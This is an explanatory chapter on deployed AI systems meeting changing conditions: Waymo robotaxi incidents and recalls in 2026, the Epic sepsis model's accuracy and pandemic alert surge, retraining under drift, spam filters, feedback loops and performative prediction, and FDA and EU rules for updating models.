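On 18 November 2026, a storm brought 2.31 inches of rain to downtown San Francisco, almost as much as an average November. Waymo had warning from the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road before the worst of the rain. It paused service at about 11 a.m., but several cars had already run into trouble by then. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reported that at least five got stuck on flooded streets, according to the mayor.

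Heavy rain was inside the domain until the pause. At least some of the cars seem to have recognised the water, since they stopped, as the car in San Antonio should have done. However, one stood in the shallowest lane of an intersection and blocked the best way through. Another stopped in a flooded intersection with a passenger inside, and company staff took half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane. Stopping may have protected the passengers from deeper water, but it obstructed other road users, who could have included an ambulance crew.

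When forecasters predicted more storms and unusually high tides for the following week, Waymo stopped the service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, before the expected flooding. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Waymo could make this decision from a forecast for the city, without relying on each car to judge each flooded street correctly.

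Meanwhile, Waymo had filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. It announced them on 20 November, and Rivers described them on 30 November. One concerned the closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent remedy, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

The other recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May a car recognised an officer's signal to stop and stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. The situation was inside the domain and the car had recognised it, but the software did not keep the car stopped once the officer was out of view. Waymo had finished updating the fleet by 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes,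 manual traffic control*.

### Crashes per mile

Waymo's main argument for keeping its cars on the road is that they crash less often than people do. An early study by its own researchers covered 7.13 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. It compared the cars' crashes per mile with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas, based on police reports and traffic volumes. The cars had about 0.4 injury crashes per million miles, against about 2.8 for people. The size of this advantage depends partly on a correction to the human figure for crashes that nobody reports to the police.

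The company has since driven far more, and from 170 million miles of data it claims to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, a rate about 92% lower. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's claims of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. All of these figures come from Waymo, which has an interest in the choice of benchmark. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) provides a partial check through the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. A falling rate does not by itself show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

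Even 170 million miles are too few to compare the death rates of robotaxis and human drivers. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have about two over that distance, and the number could easily be zero or four by chance.

Another objection is that Waymo chooses its conditions. It can withdraw its cars when a storm approaches, while the human figures include people who drive through it. This probably explains only a small part of the difference. If 2% of human driving took place in severe weather and was three times as dangerous per mile as the rest, severe weather would raise the average human crash rate by only 4%, which could not account for a gap of 82%. Differences in road type or vehicle age could matter more, and a fair benchmark has to match those too.

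A crash rate also omits most of the failures described above. The 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes don't count toward it, because the cars hit nobody. Cars that block an intersection during a blackout don't count either, even if they delay a fire engine.

Waymo's robotaxis could be safer than human drivers on average and still be dangerous in rare conditions. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and a robotaxi normally has 0.2. Suppose also that one mile in 100,000 contains a condition in which the robotaxi has an injury crash every 1,000 miles. This would raise its average by only 0.01, to 0.21 per million miles, so it would still have 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Banning robotaxis everywhere would therefore cause more injuries if their passengers went back to ordinary cars. A regulator could instead bar them only from the dangerous condition,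 which would prevent those crashes and keep nearly all of the benefit, provided that someone could tell when the condition was about to arise.

### An open road and a closed list

Developers could have named every condition involved in this year's events. Floods, power cuts, roadworks and police hand signals are familiar hazards, and Waymo had prepared for several of them. Developers missed details and combinations, such as an officer who disappears behind a lorry, a power cut that affects thousands of intersections at once or a parking place that is under water. Sceptics can argue from these events that the ODD is the wrong tool for public roads, because nobody can list in advance everything that happens on them. That objection is stronger against listing combinations of conditions than against listing the conditions themselves.

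Waymo or the DMV tightened the limits after each failure, often within a day. Defenders can reply that the ODD therefore worked as intended, and that the failures did little physical harm. It is less clear whether the new limits and repairs worked. For comparison, in another recall in December 2025, Waymo reported that cars which had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had already updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into such violations, most of which had happened after the update.

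| Date | Limit or repair | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Software update for school buses | Most of the violations under inquiry |
| 20 April 2026 | Limits at times and places with a high flood risk | A car stuck in Atlanta 30 days later |
| 16–29 June | Software update for freeway construction zones | Eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| 6 November | Narrower limits on freeway driving | Three more incidents on 9 November |
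| 10–11 November | No driverless freeway driving | No cars left on freeways to enter closed lanes |
| 23 November | No service before forecast storms | No taxis carrying passengers into the storm |

The first four measures required the car to respond correctly or the company to predict where trouble would occur, but the last two required neither. An operator always knows whether a road is a freeway and whether its service is running, but it may not know which street will flood in the next ten minutes. A limit is dependable when its boundary is easy to observe, even if conditions beyond it are unpredictable.

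If a company can redraw its domain after every failure to exclude the latest bad condition, the claim that its cars are safe within their domain becomes true by definition. Recalls provide some protection against this because they treat the old limits as a defect. In the flood recall filing, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect, not just the one that ended up in the creek.

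Broad limits remove cars even from streets that would have stayed dry and freeways with no roadworks. Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026 while it was still testing its cars in snow and other winter conditions. If it is as cautious there as in San Francisco, passengers will need other transport whenever it snows.

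## A hospital sepsis alarm before and during the pandemic

A hospital has to keep treating patients when conditions become unpredictable, but it can switch off software. In April 2020, just after Covid arrived, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a learned alarm for sepsis after nurses reported that it was going off too often. The alarm had already performed poorly on the same hospital's patients in 2019, so this is not a clear case of a predictable environment becoming unpredictable, even though the timing suggests one.

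Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors need to start treating it early with fluids and antibiotics. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 1.7 million adult hospital stays for sepsis a year in the United States and a 4% increase in mortality for each hour's delay in treatment. The early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are also common in patients without sepsis.

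Epic Systems, which makes the electronic record software used by many US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. This frozen model gives fixed weights to items from a patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medicines, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

### An ordinary year at Michigan

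Epic fitted the model to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 27,697 patients at Michigan, using records from December 2018 to October 2019. By then hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it.

These patients had 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's score reached the alert threshold of 6 in 6,971 stays (18%). The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and caught 843, so about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors gave antibiotics in time to most of the patients it caught. Wong, Otles and colleagues counted 183 patients, about four a week, whom the model caught and who had not received timely antibiotics.

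They also measured the model's AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the gap comes from how each group defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The Michigan team also required clinical signs, so the same patient could count as a sepsis case for one group and not for the other. The use of billing codes can also change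 without any change in the patients. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) mentions that differences in what hospitals are paid led to a measurable rise in recorded sepsis.

The measured accuracy of Epic's sepsis model also depends on when its predictions are made. The first version used antibiotics as an input, but a doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults in which the model looked accurate when the researchers included predictions made after tests or treatment for sepsis. According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, its reported success in identifying high-risk patients was 87% overall, 63% using only data from before clinicians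 suspected sepsis, and 53% using only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. A model that relies partly on signs of a doctor's suspicion can do well in a test and still add little to what the doctor knows.

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies of the model, covering 922,754 patients or encounters, and reports a pooled AUC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between the results reflected real differences between the hospitals rather than chance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

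In 2019, the Michigan hospital was large and well run, had plenty of past data, and was not in a crisis. An inspector could not have told from these facts that its sepsis model missed two out of three cases.

### More alerts from fewer patients

The pandemic also changed the model's environment over time. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the Epic model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, with at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned each hospital's records to the date of its first Covid case.

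| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients fell by 35% while the number of sepsis alerts rose by 43%. Two weeks later, the share of patients triggering alerts had reached 23%. Larger hospitals generally had an increase, but smaller ones varied more. Michigan paused its alerts between three and four weeks after its first Covid admission.

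Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This part of the change is a covariate shift. If nothing else had changed, the alerts would probably have been correct at least as often as before, and it would have been hard to justify switching them off for inaccuracy.

The departure of healthier patients cannot explain the whole increase. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients, not 21%. At least 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker new arrivals or from changes in care and record-keeping.

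Many of the new arrivals had Covid, which causes fever and rapid breathing and so resembles bacterial sepsis in the records. Suppose that 20 out of 100 patients with a particular combination of signs have bacterial sepsis. The hospital then admits 100 Covid patients with the same signs, of whom only two have bacterial sepsis. The risk for a patient with those signs falls from 20% to 11%, which is a concept shift, but a frozen model goes on estimating 20%. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired Michigan's committee on clinical AI, wrote that the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. They also blamed changes in patients' demographic characteristics, which on their own would be a covariate shift.

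The coronavirus can itself cause sepsis, so an alert for a Covid patient may be correct if the alarm is meant to detect any sepsis but wrong if it is meant to detect only bacterial sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found viral sepsis in 28.2% of hospital stays with a positive Covid test at five Massachusetts hospitals, and early in the pandemic a third of those patients died. Even a correct alert might prompt the wrong treatment, since antibiotics do not work against a virus. Finlayson and colleagues called the alerts spurious, but the 24-hospital study did not measure how many were correct.

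Changes in testing can also cause a concept shift. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a model that has learned to treat a doctor's order for a lactate test, a blood test used in suspected sepsis, as a sign of high risk. If a new policy requires the test for many more patients, the order becomes a weaker sign. Antibiotics may also have become a weaker sign in 2020, because doctors gave them to many Covid patients as a precaution.

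Staff shortages do not fit neatly into either category. Nurses who measure temperatures less often change the mix of records, and a missing reading that used to mean the patient seemed well may come to mean that nobody had time to take one. That would be a concept shift. A shortage also makes each alert a greater burden, even if the model is just as accurate, because checking it takes a nurse away from another patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues make this point about resources. No one has published how much each cause contributed at Michigan.

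The decision to switch off the alerts was reasonable even without that breakdown, because on the 2019 figures the model could have led to earlier treatment for only about four patients a week, and doctors could still diagnose sepsis without it. Switching off an alarm that found many cases doctors had missed would have been harder to justify.

Nurses would not have complained within a month if the changes had been slower. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes an intensive-care sepsis model that researchers trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of the later patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss about one more case and raise about seven more false alarms than it would have among patients from its training period.

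### A different alarm in similar hospitals

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, had much more encouraging results. A 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. It compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was confirmed later or never. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). Medical Xpress (2022) reported a difference of 4.5 points among patients whom the system had also flagged as high risk.

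Every patient in this comparison had an alert, and clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly. Suppose half the patients have straightforward sepsis, which kills 10%, and half have complicated illnesses, which kill 20%. If clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the straightforward cases and 40% of the complicated ones, mortality will be 13.3% in the quick group and 17.5% in the other, even if speed makes no difference. Adjustment removes this gap only if the records show which cases were complicated. Several researchers also had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company behind the commercial version.

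Even so, the study measured deaths, which an AUC does not, and followed an alarm in daily use, where clinicians could ignore it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians at one 285-bed community hospital, where TREWS had replaced a pop-up alert that appeared when a patient met a few fixed criteria. The commentary on the two alarms gives much of the credit for TREWS's better results to the nurses and doctors who helped design it. It also warns that the systems differ in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support that hospitals gave them. The contrast is therefore weak evidence about which feature matters, but it is evidence against judging an alarm by the type of hospital alone.

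There is little randomised evidence on learned sepsis alarms. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of alarms in emergency care, found that only three of 11 studies had measured the effects on treatment or patients. In one of the three, a Thai trial that randomised groups of patients, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with the learned alarm, compared with about 60% under ordinary care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of alert systems and found a 19% lower risk of death, but hospitals that install an alarm often also improve their sepsis care in other ways.

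### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that replaced the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees. Hospitals can now adjust the model to their own past patients before using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment.

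| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which it catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, so identical weights gave results that varied from mediocre to quite good. Each site also needs its own threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many of the cases that a threshold of 14 catches.

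The last row affects how the AUC should be read. Epic advises against using the score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, the score caught 60% of the remaining cases, which were 70% of the total, so it caught about 42% of all cases. Most alerts were still false at every site. Despite the newer version's better results, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

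All four health systems had adjusted the new version, so Wong, Currey and colleagues could not tell how well it works without local adjustment. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the hospitals' own data and how much from the new design.

Alerts can change how doctors treat patients, which can then change the records researchers use to evaluate the model. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by running a locally trained second version of the model at nine hospitals in and around Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. They found no drift over about five and a half months in 2024. But under three common definitions of sepsis, the same scores for the same patients gave an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, and the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. When they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC under the definition used in training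 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

At least one such alarm remained useful during the pandemic. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Ratliff and colleagues tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's hospitals, on 205,005 emergency encounters at another health system in 2020 and 2021. Wong, Currey and colleagues describe its reported performance as generally better than that of Epic's new version. A rule that barred learned alarms from hospitals during the pandemic would have excluded Sepsis Watch too.

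### A silent trial before the first alert

In the eight weeks before their first Covid cases, the 24 hospitals had alerts for 9% or 10% of their patients every week. A manager watching that figure would have seen no sign of change in the hospital or the model, but could not have told from it whether the model was missing cases. A model that misses two-thirds of cases can produce the same number of alerts every week, and the manager could find the missed cases only by comparing the alerts with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

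Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently when it enters a new clinical setting, and such a trial need not take long. Michigan had about 56 sepsis cases a week in the 2019 data, so a two-week trial would have included about 112. If the alarm's true sensitivity was 33%, the trial's estimate would usually have fallen between 24% and 42%, low enough to stop a purchase. A small hospital with one case a week would need about two years to collect that many, and might do better to pool its results with those of similar hospitals.

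Even a silent trial at Michigan in January 2020 would have included no Covid patients. To respond to a change like the pandemic, the hospital needed staff who would report strange alerts and a committee with the authority to switch the model off.

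## Retraining after deployment

Epic's sepsis alarm was frozen, so when Michigan's patients changed in 2020, the hospital could only put up with the extra alerts or switch them off. Retraining the alarm on the new patients would have been another option, much as weekly refitting kept ARGO's flu estimates accurate. Developers can use a model in a changing environment if they can retrain it and the change is slow enough for them to keep up. How slow it must be depends largely on how soon they learn the correct answers.

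### How far back the training data should go

Developers who retrain a model have to decide how much old data to include. Old examples describe conditions that have since changed, but a model fitted only to the last few days will mistake their accidents for patterns. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, express the trade-off for a classifier trained on the n most recent labelled examples. Leaving out constant factors,

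error ≈ √(d/n) + nΔ.

The error here is the model's extra error compared with the best model of its type. The flexibility of that type is d, the VC dimension from the spam-filter bound, and Δ is the most that the distribution can change from one example to the next. More data reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when

n = (d / 4Δ²)^(1/3).

With d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the best choice is about 2,900 examples:

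| Recent examples used | Error from too few data | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| 2,900 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.09 |
| 20,000 | 0.022 | 0.200 | 0.22 |

With ten times as much drift, the best n falls to about 630 examples and the error rises to 0.19. Because the formula leaves out constants, it is better for comparisons than for forecasts, and an error of 0.09 does not mean the model will make 9% more mistakes. At the best n, the error grows with the cube root of the drift, so ten times the drift about doubles the error, and halving the error requires an environment that changes one-eighth as fast.

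David Helmbold and Philip Long published early results on learning under drift in 1991, and Peter Bartlett followed in 1992. By 1998 Long had shown that an error on the order of (dΔ)^(1/3) is achievable. Mazzetto and Upfal note that this rate is tight, so no algorithm can improve on it in general.

The older methods required developers to know a limit on Δ in advance, which they rarely do. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm avoids this by comparing the newest r examples with the newest 2r. It looks for any model of the chosen type whose error rate differs noticeably between the two sets. If there is none, the older examples still resemble the newer ones, so the algorithm doubles r and compares again. It stops when it finds a clear difference. The resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee, although the constant in the proof is large. If nothing has changed,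 the algorithm uses most of the data and loses very little by checking.

Late labels add an error that no choice of window can remove. If w examples arrive between the newest labelled example and the time of use, the drift term becomes roughly (n + w)Δ. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a month and learns after two years which applicants have defaulted. Its newest labelled application is then 24,000 applications old. At the lower rate of drift in the example, this delay adds 0.24 to the error, nearly three times the original 0.09.

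The scheme also fails after a sudden jump, because Δ has to be at least as large as the biggest single change. If a new law changes 30% of the correct answers overnight, Δ is 0.3, and the formula recommends three examples and gives an error bound above 1, which guarantees nothing. The bank would do better to discard all data from before the law. Its error would be about 0.32 after 100 new labelled examples and 0.11 after 1,000. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm could find roughly the right cut-off automatically, but the bank would still have to wait for the labels.

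### Spam filters

Spam filtering is one of the oldest successful uses of machine learning, even though spammers change the filter's environment on purpose. They have a reason to stop sending whatever the filter learns to block, so the relation between an email's text and whether it is spam keeps changing.

In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham popularised a spam filter that learns from word counts. It compares how often each word occurs in a user's spam and in the user's other mail. To classify a new message, it combines the evidence from the words in it that best distinguish the two. Graham reported that on his own mail the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked nothing he wanted.

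If "mortgage" appears in 10% of spam and 1% of other mail, it is moderately good evidence of spam. A spammer who writes "m0rtgage" gets past the filter at first. But almost nobody else spells the word that way, so once users have reported a few such messages, the new spelling is much stronger evidence than the old one. Adding words typical of legitimate mail works better. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found in 2005 that a spammer could get half of the blocked messages past either of two learned filters by adding 150 or fewer such words. A filter that learns from the altered messages gives those words less weight, so the spammer has to find others.

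Spam filters can keep up because people who find spam in their inbox often report it within hours. The formula measures drift per labelled example, so a fast supply of labels compensates for a fast-changing environment. The figures in this comparison are invented and again use d = 10.

| | Large mail provider | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the environment per day | 1% | 0.1% |
| Labelled examples per day | 10,000 | 10 |
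| Change per labelled example | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Best amount of recent data | 13,600 examples (1.4 days) | 630 examples (63 days) |
| Error | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The hospital's model has more than four times the error of the mail model, even though the hospital changes ten times more slowly. An inspector who considered only the rate of change would approve the less accurate model.

Mistakes also usually do little harm. A missed spam message wastes a few seconds, and a filter normally moves suspected spam to a folder where the user can recover it. If the filter deleted those messages instead, a user could lose a job offer, and the provider would have to be more careful about releasing new versions.

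Some labels are deliberately false. Elie Bursztein, a security researcher at Google, reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter, some by reporting masses of spam as legitimate mail. Other labels are missing because few users check their spam folders and correct the filter's mistakes, so the filter affects which labels its developers receive. A mail provider can address this by delivering a small random sample of suspected spam to the inbox and seeing what users do with it. This problem is harder to solve in hospitals.

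### When a correct alarm looks false

Suppose 100 patients share a combination of signs, and 50 of them will die without early treatment. A hospital trains an alarm model on its old records. The model correctly estimates each patient's risk of death at 50%, which is above its alert threshold of 40%. Doctors respond to every alert and save 30 of the 50, so 20 patients die.

In the new records, 100 patients triggered an alert and 80 of them survived. Those 80 look like false alarms, although 30 of them survived because of the alert. A model retrained on these records estimates the risk of death at 20% and issues no alerts for such patients. Without alerts, doctors no longer give them early treatment, and 50 out of 100 die. After the next retraining, the estimate returns to 50% and the alerts resume. Each version's estimate matches the death rate in its training data, but every second version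 omits alerts that would save lives.

Feedback can also make a false alarm look correct. Many research definitions of sepsis count an antibiotic prescription as evidence of suspected infection. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics as a precaution because of an alert, a patient without sepsis may enter the next training set as a sepsis case, and the retrained model then gives similar patients higher risk scores.

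*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) warned that when clinicians change their decisions because of an imperfect model, they change how often the outcome occurs in future data. When the researchers simulated this feedback loop between models and later training data, the models degraded.

In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York used a simulation to quantify the damage. It used 130,000 critical care admissions from Mount Sinai and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023). The researchers varied how closely clinicians followed a model's predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked, then changed the patients' outcomes accordingly.

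HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) describes three scenarios in which predictive models performed worse. In the first, a single retraining reduced the specificity of a model that predicts death by 9% to 39%. Specificity here is the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. In the second, developers created the model for deaths while the hospital was already using another model, which predicted acute kidney injury. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower as a result. In the third, both models ran at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

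The second scenario shows that freezing or carefully retraining one's own model is not enough protection. A hospital that prevents some kidney injuries changes which patients die and what their records look like before death. Another company might then train a model on those records without knowing that the kidney model existed. The size of these losses depends on what is assumed about clinicians and treatment. Hospitals rarely know these things in advance, so the range is more informative than any single figure.

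In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track everyone affected by a model's predictions. With these records, developers could try to predict what each patient's risk would be without treatment, as in the earlier pneumonia example with asthma and intensive care. But in the invented hospital, doctors treated all 100 alerted patients. The new data therefore include no untreated patients with the same signs, so they lack coverage where the alarm was most effective.

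A hospital could restore that coverage by withholding a random share of alerts. This is easy to defend when an alarm's benefit is unproven, since it amounts to a clinical trial, but hard when the alarm saves 30 lives in 100. Experts could instead review patients' charts without withholding alerts, but they would still have to guess what would have happened without treatment, and their labels would arrive more slowly.

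### Whether repeated retraining settles down

The alarm that switches on and off with every retraining is an example of what Juan Perdomo and colleagues call performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it is supposed to predict. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), they write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

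θ_next = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ_current).

They prove that the parameters converge to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The loss must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ, a condition called strong convexity. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or parameters change. Retraining therefore settles if the environment's response is weak enough.

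A gradual version of the hospital example makes this easier to see. Suppose doctors treat patients more intensively the higher the predicted risk θ, so that the death rate becomes

0.5 − a·θ,

where a is the strength of the response. For half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, and ε equals a, so the condition is a < 1. With a = 0.5, successive versions predict 50%, 25%, 37.5% and 31.25%, and they approach 33.3%. With a = 1 they alternate between 50% and 0% forever.

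An alarm with a threshold is worse than either case. When the estimate falls below the threshold, say from 41% to 39%, the alert disappears and the treatment changes completely. A tiny change in the model near the threshold can therefore have a large effect on the data, and no finite ε bounds the response.

A model that settles down after repeated retraining may still not be useful. The predicted risk of 33.3% matches the observed death rate only because doctors treat patients in response to that prediction. The same patients would have a 50% risk of death if doctors sent them home. A regulator who checked only that successive versions agreed with each other and with the latest records would miss this.

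Perdomo and colleagues also show that strong convexity is necessary. Without it, repeated retraining can fail to settle even if the data respond only slightly to the model. The loss of a neural network generally isn't strongly convex in its parameters, so the result didn't cover the most widely used models. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxed the requirement by modeling the data as responding to the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The loss then needs to be strongly convex only in the predictions, as squared error is.

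In a modified form of that framework, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) gives the condition √ε·M / γ < 1, where M is the largest possible slope of the loss and ε uses a different measure of how far the data move. Finding ε is difficult in practice because records from one version do not show how the data would have looked under another. A hospital would have to use different versions and compare what happened.

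### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates to medical devices before manufacturers make them. Manufacturers normally need a new marketing submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets them instead include a predetermined change control plan in the original submission. Once the agency has authorised the plan, they can make the changes it covers without another submission.

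FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, asks for a plan in three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the method for developing, testing and releasing them, which the FDA calls the modification protocol;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

An earlier version of the guidance, from December 2024, describes several hypothetical devices. One is software that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen in an intensive care unit and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, a new version must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity may not fall more than a fixed margin below the original's.

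The FDA leaves the percentages blank, but a hypothetical example shows how demanding such a test is. Suppose the original catches 90% of cases and the margin is 3 percentage points. If the new version also catches 90%, the manufacturer needs about 400 true cases before a 95% confidence interval excludes a sensitivity below 87%. With 100 cases, the interval would extend down to 84%, so the manufacturer could not release the update under the plan.

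If the version passes, the manufacturer documents the change, updates the labelling and tells users. If the retrained model can now also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this ability, because the existing plan contains no method for testing it.

The FDA considers three types of change suitable for a plan. The manufacturer may improve measured performance by retraining on new data from the same population and type of signal. It may extend the software to other equipment that produces the same signal, such as another make of scanner, or make limited additions to the inputs. It may also adapt the device to a particular group within the population the agency authorised it for. None of these changes may alter the device's intended use.

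In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer) from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer must make a new submission, even though the plan covered the update itself. This rule seems sensible because a new way of labelling cases can make a model look better without changing what it does for patients. Significant departures from an authorised plan would generally make the device unlawful to sell.

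In February 2020, before the 2022 law, the agency had already authorised Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for future changes. However, it wrote in a 2019 discussion paper that the AI devices it had authorised by then typically used algorithms that the manufacturer had locked before sale.

The guidance does allow for continually learning devices. The FDA says it will consider plans in which software installs changes automatically, and recommends that manufacturers limit what such updates can do. A plan may also let the device adapt differently at each hospital. This would suit the sepsis alarm, which needed a different threshold in each health system. But every local version needs its own evidence, and a single hospital may not have 400 cases to test it on.

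### European rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act deals with the same two problems, feedback and repeated approval, in separate articles. Both articles concern high-risk systems, which include systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and AI in many regulated products.

Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must also take measures against any feedback loops that remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats such loops as one source of distribution shift, alongside changes in data collection such as a new X-ray machine.

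Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires the provider to repeat the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. In the version in the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The EU amended Article 43 in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the Commission's online text does not yet include the amendments.

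The exception resembles an FDA plan, but the initial review may be much weaker. The FDA reviews each plan itself. Under Article 43 as the Commission displays it, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, assess their own systems without an outside body. Such a provider would both decide which future changes to allow and judge whether its plan for them was adequate. Medical devices follow their own procedures, which often involve an outside assessor.

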